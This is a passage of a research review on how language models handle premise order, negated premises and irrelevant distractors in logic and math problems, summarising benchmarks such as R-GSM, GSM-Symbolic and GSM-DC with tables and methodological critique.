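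Other orders affected the models differently. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order moved further from that of the proof. GPT-4-turbo usually did better with a fully reversed list than with a shuffled one, perhaps because it could work through the reversed list backwards. But with 12 rules, its worst score was at τ = 0.5, where about three quarters of the pairs are still in proof order. The same happened with 5 and with 10 distracting rules, though not consistently in shorter problems. Distance from proof order therefore doesn't fully explain GPT-4-turbo's scores.

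Order matters more when a proof needs more rules. With four needed rules and no distractors, GPT-4-turbo was right about 99% of the time in every order. The gap in accuracy between proof order and shuffled orders was 5.5 percentage points with eight rules and nearly 16 with twelve.

Distracting rules, which the researchers scattered among the needed ones, made the problems harder still. In this table, "shuffled" is the average for τ of 0.5, 0 and −0.5:

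| Correct proofs, 12 needed rules | No distracting rules | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, proof order | 96.5% | 80.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo, shuffled | 80.8% | 57.2% | 40.0% |
| PaLM 2-L, proof order | 88.0% | 64.0% | 36.5% |
| PaLM 2-L, shuffled | 66.5% | 38.2% | 18.2% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that distracting rules magnify the effect of order, but this depends on the measure. In percentage points, both models' losses from shuffling grew with five distracting rules and shrank again with ten. As a share of the problems a model could solve in proof order, the losses kept growing. Shuffling reduced PaLM 2-L's correct proofs by 24% without distracting rules, 40% with five and 50% with ten.

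The researchers also tested whether these results arose because models overlook information in the middle of a prompt. They put the needed rules in one block at the beginning, middle or end of a list with ten distracting rules. With 12 needed rules in proof order, PaLM 2-L proved 36.5%, 36.5% and 35.0% of the statements, respectively. With the rules in reverse order, it proved 17.0%, 17.0% and 16.0%. Moving the block therefore made almost no difference, while reversing the rules within it cut the score by more than half.

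This control shows that the order effect is separate from models' neglect of information in the middle of a prompt, at least in problems of under 300 tokens. It is also evidence against a preference for early premises in PaLM 2-L, because a model with that preference would have done better with the needed rules at the top. But the test covered only one model.

### Invented facts

When the rules were out of order, models often made up facts. Suppose Alice is A, and the problem lists "If B, then C" before "If A, then B". A solver should skip the first rule until it has used the second. A model that goes down the list in order may instead write "Alice is B", as if this were given, and conclude that she is C.

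Because the invented fact happens to be true here, the final answer doesn't reveal the mistake.

When a proof needed 12 rules, PaLM 2-L invented facts in 8.5% of its answers if the rules were listed in proof order and in 30.0% if they were listed in reverse. GPT-4-turbo's rate rose from 1.5% to 12.5%. GPT-3.5-turbo more often claimed wrongly that the statement couldn't be proved, in 24.5% of its answers with the rules in proof order and in 50% to 55% with the rules shuffled.

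Chen and colleagues attribute the invented facts to models' tendency to use rules in the order given, even when the next rule doesn't apply yet. This explanation fits the increase, but they counted only the types of error. To confirm it, they would have needed to count how often the invented fact was the one the next rule on the list required.

They suggest that the tendency may come from the models' training texts or from their design, since a model processes text from left to right. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) showed an effect of this design in a different task, answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. Models scored over 14 points higher when the passage came before the question and options than when it came after. When the options come first, the model processes them without access to the passage.

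Something similar could happen with rules. When "If B, then C" comes first, a model processes the rule before it can tell whether Alice is B. But it can look back at all the rules while writing its proof, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

Chen and colleagues also argue that order affects models much more than people. People do prefer premises that let them draw a conclusion at once, but the cited human studies used different problems. One changed whether a rule came before or after a fact, whereas Chen and colleagues reordered up to 12 rules. Nobody gave people the same 12-rule problems, so the size of the difference is unknown.

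### School problems with rearranged sentences

Chen and colleagues then built R-GSM, a set of 220 matched pairs of school mathematics problems. One problem in each pair comes from GSM8K and has at least five sentences. To make the other, the researchers rearranged the sentences by hand, keeping the question at the end and the answer the same.

In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in 20-dollar bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into 5-dollar bills. He ends up with 240 bills. The rearranged version mentions the lost bills only after saying that he changes his money into 5-dollar bills. All four models solved the original and failed on the rearranged version. The solution printed in the paper subtracts the 10 bills at the end and gets 290.

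The published percentages are enough to work out how many problems each model solved in only one of the two versions:

| | Original | Rearranged | Solved only in the original | Solved only when rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 94.1% | 85.0% | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2-L | 86.4% | 79.5% | 23 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 80.5% | 69.1% | 45 | 20 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.3% | 51.8% | 52 | 18 |

These drops don't estimate the effect of a random reordering, because the researchers saved work by running a program that tried one ordering after another until a model failed. They could use that ordering for the rewritten problem if it kept the answer the same.

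Such a search can find failures even if order has no systematic effect. A five-sentence problem with the question fixed at the end has 23 other orderings. If a model had a 5% chance of failing on each of these for reasons unrelated to order, the search would find at least one failure in 69% of problems. The paper doesn't name the model used for the search. If it was one of the four in the table, that model's drop is probably the most exaggerated.

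R-GSM therefore shows that many problems have harmful orderings, but not how common those orderings are. The logic puzzles don't have this weakness, because the researchers set the orders before seeing the models' answers.

Some of the rearranged problems are also harder to understand. In the new version of Thomas's story, the reader has to realise that a loss mentioned near the end happened near the beginning. Chen and colleagues attribute 45% of GPT-4-turbo's new errors to overlooking the order of events. Failing to reconstruct a story isn't quite the same as choosing the wrong premise. Without human scores, it is also hard to say how difficult the rearranged stories are.

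A smaller change can be enough, though. In a problem about bumper cars, the researchers moved the sentence "The rink also has yellow cars" forward by one place. GPT-4-turbo then misread the next sentence, which gives the number of blue cars, as about yellow cars. It left the 30 blue cars out of its calculation and answered 53 instead of 23.

### Rewriting problems in the order of their solutions

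In *The Curse of Verbalization*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on harder mathematics and somewhat newer models. They had GPT-4o list each problem's conditions in the order a reference solution uses them, then rewrite the problem in that order or in reverse. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH (a collection of competition problems) and AIME (a difficult American school competition).

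GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all did better when the problem gave its premises in the order the solution used them. This held whether the models were scored on the majority of up to 15 attempts or on whether any attempt succeeded. Reversed problems were usually a little harder than the originals, but GPT-4o did slightly better on the reversed AIME problems.

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues didn't search for orderings that made a model fail. But their method has a different weakness: GPT-4o may have made the wording clearer as well as changing the order. Clearer wording would raise scores for both rewritten versions, which could explain why reversing the order did so little harm. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two rewritten versions, and scores were higher for the one that follows the order of the solution.

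It is less clear that this reveals a weakness in the models, because much of the difficulty of a competition problem is finding the right order of steps. Presenting the conditions in that order gives away part of the solution, which would probably help a person too.

The order of the premises changed DeepSeek-R1's majority answers only slightly, though the chance that at least one attempt succeeded still followed the expected pattern. The researchers limited the model to between 256 and 4,096 tokens, very little for a reasoning model, so these results don't show how much order would matter if it could finish its reasoning.

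Zhou and colleagues believe that models tend to mention things in the order they read them, and that this tendency holds back their reasoning. To measure it, they gave 12 models mathematical-sounding problems full of nonsense words and compared the order of these words in the problem and the answer. Models whose answers departed more from the original order also ranked higher in mathematics and coding, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.87.

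However, the score reflects repetition as well as reordering. It counts the changes needed to turn one sequence of words into the other and divides by the length of the longer sequence. The researchers calculate that an answer that mentions three words twice each in the original order (*aabbcc* instead of *abc*) scores 0.5. If it mentions each word four times, still in order, the score is 0.75, about the same as DeepSeek-R1's 0.758. Reasoning models often repeat the same terms, so at least part of the correlation may come from repetition.

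### Training and reordering

If the order of the premises doesn't affect the answer, a developer can shuffle the premises to make extra training examples. *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025) uses this method, which improved the models' reasoning. The method can work even if a model still distinguishes between orders. Among the 16 small models studied in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (Tao, 2026), the more accurate ones distinguished different orders more clearly in their internal states.

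Zhou and colleagues had less success. They trained three models on 1,000 problems from each dataset whose conditions appeared in a different order from the one used in the solution. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 38.9% to 44.4%, Mixtral-8x7B fell from 29.6% to 20.4%, and Gemma-3 stayed at 59.3%. These percentages are all consistent with a test set of just 54 problems, which would make Llama's gain three problems and Mixtral's loss five. Asking the models to put the conditions in the right order before solving also gave mixed results. Tests this small can't establish whether either method works.

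Another approach is to reorder the premises before solving the problem. *Premises Reordering in Forward Chaining Improves LLM Symbolic Reasoning* describes a system that puts the premises in the order a forward proof would use them. A language model then translates them into formal logic, and a separate program solves the problem. The system did better than comparable ones on three sets of logic problems.

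Reordering the premises this way requires doing some of the reasoning in advance. To put "If A, then B" before "If B, then C", the system has to detect that the second rule depends on the first. This is fairly easy when the rules are short and regular, but in a long story problem, finding these dependencies may be as hard as solving the problem.

### When reversing the premises helps

Proof order isn't always the safest order. Sometimes a sequence that feels natural leads people and models to a conclusion that doesn't follow. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, give this example:

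- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

In earlier research, 60% of people agreed that it follows that Mary has an ace. It doesn't, because Sally could have a king while the second alternative is the true one, and then Mary may have no ace. The word "king" matches the first alternative, and people discard the second too early. This resembles selecting facts by shared words, except that the match leads people to choose between two halves of one premise.

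The order matters because the match can mislead only someone who is already considering the two alternatives. A person who reads about Sally first has no alternatives to discard yet.

Richardson and colleagues used a formal theory of such errors to generate 383 problems and gave them to 38 models. Reversing the premises turned 68% of the predicted fallacies into correct answers for GPT-4.5, 50% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across all the models, the share ranged from 20% to 88%.

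These percentages probably overstate the benefit. They cover only the problems on which a model first committed the fallacy, so they can include answers that would have changed on a second attempt anyway. They also leave out any new fallacies that the reversal caused. The paper's significance tests seem to leave these out too. GPT-4.5's result, for example, matches a comparison between 25 fallacies out of 383 before the reversal and 8 after it, with no new ones added. Finding the net effect would require comparing all the fallacies in each order.

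Some of the figures also rest on very few cases. OpenAI's o1-mini has a rate of 50%, but its test result is consistent with the model having committed only two of the predicted fallacies, one of which disappeared.

### Where order still matters

The order of the premises in a short problem now matters little for large recent models. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), reshuffling alone changed the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT models by at most 1.4 points. No one seems to have rerun Chen and colleagues' 12-rule puzzles on the models of late 2026, but GPT-4-turbo already solved more than three quarters of them in every order when there were no distracting rules.

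Order still affects accuracy on puzzles that require combining many constraints, even for some reasoning models. *RiddleBench* (2025) shuffled the sentences in puzzles about family relationships and seating plans. The accuracy of QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, fell from 42.5% to 35.8% on the family puzzles and from 17.7% to 14.0% on the seating plans. But adding an irrelevant sentence to the family puzzles raised the model's accuracy by 2.7 points, so changes of a few points may be partly due to chance.

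Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*. Their puzzles consist of statements such as "Either Anna is on the Red team or Ben is on the Blue team". The model has to decide whether all the statements can be true together and, if so, find an assignment that makes them all true. A program generated four families of puzzles with different logical structures, and the researchers presented each puzzle's statements both in the order the program built them and in a random order.

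Es-sebbani and colleagues tested four reasoning models: two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Shuffling changed accuracy significantly in all four problem families. It improved accuracy in one of them, which contains many pairs of statements that together force two people onto the same team or onto opposite teams. They suggest that models settled on a wrong pattern too early when related statements were side by side.

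The researchers show the size of these effects only in a graph. They also counted unfinished answers as wrong, and one of the Phi-4 models ran out of space in 30.5% of its answers, while GPT-OSS-120B finished all of its answers. If shuffled puzzles take longer to work through, some of that Phi-4 model's apparent errors may be unfinished answers.

In another family of puzzles, a single statement links two otherwise separate groups of statements. Moving this link from early to late in the list had no significant effect, although a model with a strong preference for early premises should have handled an early link better. There were only ten puzzles for each position, so the test could have missed a small effect. Es-sebbani and colleagues attribute the result to the models often restating the puzzle as an unordered set of constraints before trying to solve it.

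## Premises that contain a negation

"Xavier doesn't have 3 more apples than Ivan" rules out only one possible count for Xavier. If Ivan has 5 apples, Xavier can't have 8, but he could have 7 or 70. When a problem asks for an exact count, a solver can't calculate anything from this sentence and is right to skip it.

All the negated distractors that Aoki and colleagues used were of this kind, so a model that skips them could be following a shortcut or reasoning correctly.

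The sentence about Xavier becomes essential if another premise is that he has either 5 or 8 apples. Ivan has 5, so the sentence rules out 8 for Xavier and leaves 5. A solver that skips every premise containing "not" couldn't tell which number is right.

### A problem that needs its "not"

An even simpler problem has two premises:

- Exactly one of Anna and Ben has the key.
- Ben doesn't have the key.

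Anna must have it, but this doesn't follow without the premise about Ben. Logicians call this form a disjunctive syllogism. *JustLogic* (2025), a collection of deduction problems, includes it along with other forms that need a negated premise. In one of them, the dog is happy if the sky is blue. The dog is not happy, so the sky is not blue.

A model can fail the key problem in at least three ways. It can skip the premise about Ben, use it but read it as positive, or lean towards answering "no" whatever the premises say. Two separate questions tell these failures apart, provided that the model may also answer "can't tell":

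| What the model does | "Does Anna have the key?" | "Does Ben have the key?" |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the premise correctly | yes | no |
| Skips the premise | can't tell | can't tell |
| Reads it as "Ben has the key" | no | yes |
| Favors the answer "no" | no | no |

Only skipping the premise is a selection shortcut. A model that skipped the premise and had to answer yes or no would have to guess, and its guesses could match any of the other rows.

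A fair test needs a large set of such problems with a few further controls:

- Some answers should depend on a negated premise and others on a positive one, and there should be distractors of both kinds. Otherwise a blanket rule about "not" could succeed.
- Each problem should have a version with the same meaning but without the word "not", such as "Ben lacks the key". A model that solves only this version probably has trouble with the word itself.
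- Another version should say "Ben has the key", which reverses the answer. A model that overlooks "not" will answer both versions the same way.
- Any worked examples should use negated premises as often as they ignore them.
- The researchers should record which premises the model uses as well as its answer.

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a problem generator that meets some of these conditions. Each problem lists facts, rules and several possible conclusions, only one of which follows. To make the other conclusions unprovable, the generator removes a premise or reverses part of one, for example by changing "Alice is a cat" to "Alice is not a cat". This change can detect a model that overlooks "not", but not one that skips the whole sentence, because the conclusion is also unprovable without that sentence. Skipping negated premises causes errors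 only when the correct proof uses one, and the generator also allows such proofs.

Wang and colleagues trained models on these problems. Longer proofs required more training steps, and the number of steps grew faster with proof length each time they added a kind of logical expression, including negation. Negation therefore makes long proofs harder to learn, but the number of steps doesn't show whether models skip negated premises or misread them.

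### Where the idea of "not" as a cue comes from

Aoki and colleagues based their negation shortcut partly on *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019). In that paper's task, a system has to choose which of two assumptions makes an argument work. In one example, the argument is that Google is not a harmful monopoly because people can choose not to use it. The two assumptions are that other search engines don't redirect to Google and that they all do.

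BERT got 77% of the test questions right in its best run and 71% in a typical one, while untrained people averaged 80%. BERT's scores were suspiciously high, because the task requires knowledge about search engines and monopolies that the model had not been given.

Niven and Kao found that the word "not" helped predict the correct answer. In 64% of the arguments, only one of the two assumptions contained it, and that assumption was correct in 61% of those cases. When they trained and tested BERT on the assumptions alone, without the claim or the reason, its best run reached 71% accuracy.

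To remove the cue, they added a copy of each argument with the opposite claim, in this case that Google *is* a harmful monopoly. This swaps the right and wrong assumptions, so every word appears equally often in right assumptions and wrong ones. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average fell to 50%, the same as guessing.

The word "not" can't explain BERT's success by itself. In the test questions where this cue applied, it indicated the right assumption only 52% of the time. A system that used the cue on those questions and guessed on the rest would have scored about 52% overall. Niven and Kao also found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and BERT probably combined many of them. BERT relied less on "not" than simpler systems did.

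The cue also worked in the opposite direction from the one Aoki and colleagues proposed, because in this dataset a system did better by *choosing* the sentence with "not". The study is good evidence that a system can learn a rule about "not" if its training examples reward one, but it gives no reason to expect that models in general avoid negated sentences.

### Changing "plausible" to "implausible"

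*Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models handle negative words such as "implausible" and "unreasonable". In the main task, a model had to judge whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible. The prompt supplied the reasoning, for example that Judy Tate plays turboglide, an invented sport, and that the action in the sentence happens in turboglide. The correct answer is then "yes", but it becomes "no" if the model is asked whether the sentence is implausible.

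Each prompt began with three worked examples. The researchers used 1,000 questions for this task and repeated the test with ten pairs of words. They tested 31 models in all and focused on 14. These are the average results for six of them:

| Model | Real sports, "plausible" | Invented sports, "plausible" | Invented sports, negative word in examples and question | Invented sports, negative word only in question | Share of "no" answers when only the question was negative |
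|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.0% | 56.7% | 92.3% | 66.6% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.7% | 59.8% | 72.8% | 36.6% | 87.1% |
| LLaMA-65B | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.7% | 22.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA-30B | 99.8% | 84.9% | 99.0% | 4.9% | 50.2% |
| OPT-66B | 91.7% | 85.3% | 35.8% | 37.4% | 88.3% |
| BLOOM | 99.2% | 89.2% | 50.5% | 49.4% | 99.9% |

About half of the correct answers were "yes" and half "no", so guessing would score 50%.

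The cleanest way to measure the effect of the negative word is to change only the question and keep the examples and invented sports the same. When "plausible" became "implausible", the accuracy of LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, fell from 84.9% to 4.9%. The model almost always gave the answer that would have been right for "plausible", as if the prefix weren't there. It answered "no" about half the time, so it wasn't just favoring one answer.

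BLOOM, an open model with about as many parameters as GPT-3.5, fell to 49.4% because it answered "no" to nearly every question. When the worked examples also contained the negative word, it answered "yes" every time. BLOOM scored much higher than LLaMA-30B even though it had stopped distinguishing between the questions, while LLaMA-30B still followed the reasoning and missed only the prefix.

The model families also differed in how much the examples helped, and size alone doesn't explain the differences. The two largest LLaMA models did well once the examples contained the negative word, but OPT-66B, another Meta model of about the same size as LLaMA-65B, still scored below chance.

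GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99.0% on ordinary questions about real sports to 66.6% on negative questions about invented ones. The invented sports caused this drop, since GPT-4 scored even lower on them, 56.7%, when the question said "plausible" instead of using a negative word. In a similar task about the weights of animals, the negative word did reduce its accuracy, from 88.6% to 77.8%.

The models had no premises to choose between, because the negative word was in the question and the prompt supplied all the reasoning. The study documents misreading and a preference for "no", but it can't show whether models avoid negated premises.

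### Newer models and negated questions

Models from 2026 still often answer as if a negation weren't there. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is *not* the capital of Spain?" After answering the ordinary question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the negated one in 52% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40%, and the six open models ranged from 37% to 71%.

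The six open models were more likely to repeat their original answer to the negated question when they were more confident in it. This looks like a weakness, because a model that can identify Madrid as the capital of Spain should be better able to exclude it. But people rarely ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so a model could treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question the user more likely meant, which would be a reasonable guess in ordinary conversation.

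Small open models can also respond to a negation too weakly to reach the right answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, had models complete sentences such as "An animal that cannot fly is a ...", for which some models gave "bird" a higher probability than a right answer. Adding the negation shifted the probabilities towards the right answer in 95% to 98% of cases, but the right answer ended up more probable than the wrong one in only 45% to 58% of the negated sentences, compared with 92% to 97% of the positive ones.

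*Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) reports that performance on NeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with negation, doesn't consistently improve with model size.

A model that prefers one answer can appear to have trouble with negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes/no questions about sentences such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party." Each model's score was the lower of two accuracies, one on questions where "yes" was correct and one on questions where "no" was correct. A model that always answers "no" therefore scores zero, even if most of the correct answers are "no".

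Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance. Some models had a strong bias toward "yes" and others toward "no", even when the question contained no negation. Research by Braun found a general bias toward "no" in English, but Hasan and colleagues, who cite that research, report results suggesting that the direction of the bias depends on the model.

The wording of a negation also mattered. Accuracy differed by as much as 64 percentage points between questions that used a negative adjective ("Is it incorrect that ...?") and ones that used "not" ("Is it not correct that ...?"). Hasan and colleagues treat the two as equivalent but acknowledge that English speakers often use the version with "not" to invite agreement. Some answers they counted as wrong may therefore reflect a normal reading of the question.

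### Puzzles with negated clues

Zebra puzzles can have negation in their premises, which are the clues the solver uses to work out who lives in which house. In *MultiZebraLogic*, Bruun and Smart (2025) generated puzzles in which every clue was necessary, then added irrelevant ones. To keep only necessary clues, their program removed each clue in turn and put it back only if the puzzle no longer had exactly one solution.

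One of the puzzles has two houses and says that the handball player does not live in house 2. The solver needs this clue to place the handball player in house 1. Another clue says that the person with glasses does not live in house 1, which is irrelevant because the solver doesn't have to work out where that person lives. A solver therefore can't judge a clue's relevance by the word "not", because it would either skip a clue it needs or waste effort on the glasses.

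Bruun and Smart tested whether certain types of clue made puzzles harder for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Four of the 14 types were negated. If the model avoided negated clues, puzzles with many of them should have been harder, but no type of clue was consistently harder across puzzle sizes. The model solved only 42% of the largest puzzles they analysed, so harder clues could still have lowered its score.

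This counts against a strong avoidance of negation, but the test wasn't very sensitive. It had only 100 puzzles of each size for estimating the effects of 14 types of clue. The program also tended to keep the most informative clues, which often aren't the negated ones. *ZebraLogic* (2025), an earlier English benchmark, deliberately picked simple positive clues more often than negated ones. A model can score high on that kind of benchmark and still have some trouble with "not".

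### Rules that apply when something is not true

In other puzzles, the solver has to apply rules with a negated condition. In *PrologMCP*, Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) tested models on 400 problems from PARARULE-Plus, a collection of such puzzles about people and animals. GPT-4.1, which answered in one word without reasoning first, scored 76.2%. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 99.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 100% with its reasoning mode on.

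Even without that mode, Sonnet 4.6 scored 98.8%. The researchers had told it to answer in one word, but its answers averaged 160 tokens, so it was probably writing out some reasoning anyway. GPT-4.1's lower score may therefore be due more to the lack of written reasoning than to a particular difficulty with "not".

On a harder selection of these problems, the two reasoning models scored 95% and 94%. PARARULE-Plus has an unusual convention that the solver must check a negated condition only against the facts stated at the start. Suppose the only starting fact is that Anna is quiet, and the rules are that quiet people are kind and people who are not kind are rough. The starting fact doesn't mention kindness, so Anna counts as rough as well as kind. Most readers would conclude that she is kind and that the rule about rough people doesn't apply to her. The prompts explained the convention, but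 a model that fails to follow it can make a mistake even if it doesn't overlook the negated rule.

Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026), in *Not What You Meant*, made the meaning of "not" itself the subject of the test. Their puzzles include circular rules, of which this is a simple example:

- Anna is on duty if Ben is not on duty.
- Ben is on duty if Anna is not on duty.

Either of them could be on duty, but not both. Whether a solver should conclude that Anna is on duty depends on the convention. Under one convention, the answer is yes because she is on duty in at least one consistent possibility. Under a second, she has to be on duty in every consistent possibility, so the answer is no. Under a third, the answer is undetermined, and under a fourth, the solver searches step by step and never finishes. The prompt specified which convention the model should use.

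Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered all of these questions correctly under all four conventions. But in the study by Yoon and colleagues, the same Claude model answered about 40% of the negated questions the same way it had answered the original versions. The model can therefore apply negated rules reliably in a formal puzzle and still mishandle "not" in a short question. The puzzles state their conventions, which leaves less room to guess what the user meant.

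The open models did much worse, scoring between 31% and 74% depending on the model and convention. Given a circular set of rules, Llama3-8B sometimes misread the negated rules rather than skipping them. It worked through them as if they were positive and concluded that the statement was true. The open models also changed their answers in 54% to 67% of cases when the researchers only reordered the rules, so negation can't explain all of their errors.

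Bao and colleagues then asked these models only to translate the rules into a logic program, which a separate solver ran. On a set of 44 puzzles, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose from 49% to 74% and that of Qwen2.5-coder-32B from 59% to 95%. So the models could usually translate the negated rules correctly, and applying them was harder. Translation doesn't test selection, though, because the model has to include every rule, relevant or not.

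### Choosing cards that say "no"

The closest recent test of selection under negation uses the Wason selection task, a classic psychology experiment. The participant sees four cards and a rule, such as "a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled", and has to choose the cards that could reveal a violation. The right choices are "blood" and "no gloves". If the rule is instead that the nurse must *not* wear gloves, the right choices are "blood" and "gloves".

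Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine open models 80 problems about obligations and 80 about arbitrary pairs of numbers and letters. They wanted to know whether models choose whatever the rule mentions and overlook the "not", a habit that psychologists call matching bias. The table shows how often three models chose the card that violates the second half of the rule, such as "gloves" or "no gloves". Each percentage covers 40 problems:

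| Violating card chosen | Obligation, card shows the thing named | Obligation, card shows the opposite | Numbers and letters, card shows the thing named | Numbers and letters, card shows the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 47.5% | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.5% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 5.0% |

Abe and colleagues conclude that the models' errors on obligations fit matching bias. For gpt-oss-20b, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, avoidance of negation fits at least as well. The model often failed to choose cards that contain a negation, such as "no gloves". The gap disappeared with numbers and letters, where no card contains a negation because the opposite of a lowercase "b" is a capital "B". But the obligations also differ from the other rules in subject, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

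Avoiding negation can't explain Gemma's errors with numbers and letters, because those cards contain none. All five models without built-in reasoning had a gap in the same direction on those cards, as matching bias predicts. The larger gpt-oss model had no gap on either kind of rule.

### How much support avoidance has

The evidence that models avoid negated premises is weak. The clearest results come from distractors that a careful solver would also skip. When Aoki and colleagues compared plain and negated versions of the same sentence in school problems, GPT-3.5 used both about equally often. The best recent sign of avoidance is the errors gpt-oss-20b makes on cards like "no gloves". But this is one small model, and choosing a card to check isn't quite the same as choosing a premise to reason from.

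There is much better evidence that models have trouble understanding negation, especially in questions, than that they avoid premises containing it. A test that counts only wrong answers may not distinguish the two problems. If a model is given the premise "Ben does not have the key" and concludes that Ben has it, the model has picked the right premise but misread it. Teaching it to pay more attention to negated sentences might not help.

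Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol got perfect scores, so any tendency they have to avoid negated rules is too weak to stop them from using one when the puzzle requires it. They could still prefer a positive premise when a negated one would work equally well. Correct answers don't reveal such a preference, and no one seems to have tested for it with matched premises.

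## Many irrelevant facts in one problem

Aoki and colleagues added one distractor to each problem in their first experiment. But users often give a model far more irrelevant material, for instance by pasting in a whole email thread. If a model picks premises by surface cues, every extra premise is another chance to pick the wrong one, so researchers have also varied the number of distractors.

### Irrelevant sentences and misleading clauses

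The early tests added only one thing to each problem. In GSM-IC, the 2023 dataset from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, it was an irrelevant sentence. The paper also reported that sampling several solutions and taking the most common answer helped the models of the time, as did telling them to ignore irrelevant information.

A year later, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on math problems with added clauses that look relevant but shouldn't change the answer. In one problem, reproduced in the newsletter article *How do you check if an LLM is good at math?*, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but a model that subtracts the small ones gets 185. Such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and GPT-4o,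 the best model in the study, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

A blog post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), disputes this. The original problems with added clauses weren't public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified only 117 of the new clauses as truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

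Some of the rejected clauses clearly mattered. One said that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. This changes his score, so a model that uses the clause is reading the problem correctly.

The filter may have removed too many clauses, though. A clause that confuses language models may also look ambiguous to the model that checks it, so GPT-5.5 may have kept the clauses that models find easiest to dismiss. A second model often disagreed with GPT-5.5 and would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, but the drops were indistinguishable from zero with either selection. The post makes a good case that much of the original drop came from ambiguous wording, but it doesn't show that models can ignore every irrelevant clause.

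### Problems built from a network of quantities

Yang and colleagues avoided most of this ambiguity in GSM-DC, the problem set for their 2025 study of distraction. A program builds a network in which arrows show which quantities depend on which others. It chooses one path to the quantity in the question and attaches other quantities as distractors. Distractors may depend on needed quantities but not the other way around, so they can't affect the answer. The program then turns each quantity into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

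One of the problems in the paper has these premises, slightly reworded:

- Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets.
- Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets.
- Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets.
- The number of Seafood Supermarkets at Arts Campus is the sum of Science Park's Zion Markets, Arts Campus's T&T Supermarkets and Arts Campus's Meat Markets.
- Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets.

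The question is how many Meat Markets Arts Campus has. To answer it, the solver needs the number of Zion Markets, which depends on the number of T&T Supermarkets at Arts Campus. There are 3 T&T Supermarkets, which gives 4 Zion Markets and then 16 Meat Markets. To keep numbers small, GSM-DC replaces every result with its remainder after division by 5, so 16 becomes 1.

The premises about Engineering Campus and the Seafood Supermarkets are distractors. The second mentions both the place and the type of shop in the question, so a solver that matched words would probably pick it.

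Besides path accuracy (every needed quantity and no others), Yang and colleagues measure step accuracy, which also requires every calculation to be correct, and answer accuracy, which considers only the final number. Here is how four possible solutions would score:

| Written solution | Path | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T&T 3, Zion 4, Meat 1 | right | right | right |
| T&T 3, Zion 4, Meat 2 | right | wrong | wrong |
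| T&T 3, Engineering's T&T 4, Zion 4, Meat 1 | wrong | wrong | right |
| T&T 3, Meat 4 × 3 = 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The paper's definition of step accuracy doesn't mention unneeded quantities, so the third solution would pass under it. But the paper also calls path accuracy a looser version of step accuracy, and step accuracy is never higher than path accuracy in its tables. The scoring program therefore seems to require the right path for both measures.

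Of the three metrics, path accuracy is the closest to a measure of premise selection because it ignores arithmetic. This matters in GSM-DC, which uses an unusual arithmetic based on remainders. In one example, GPT-4o-mini chose all the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0 instead of 4, the correct result under these rules. The solution therefore had the right path but the wrong steps and answer.

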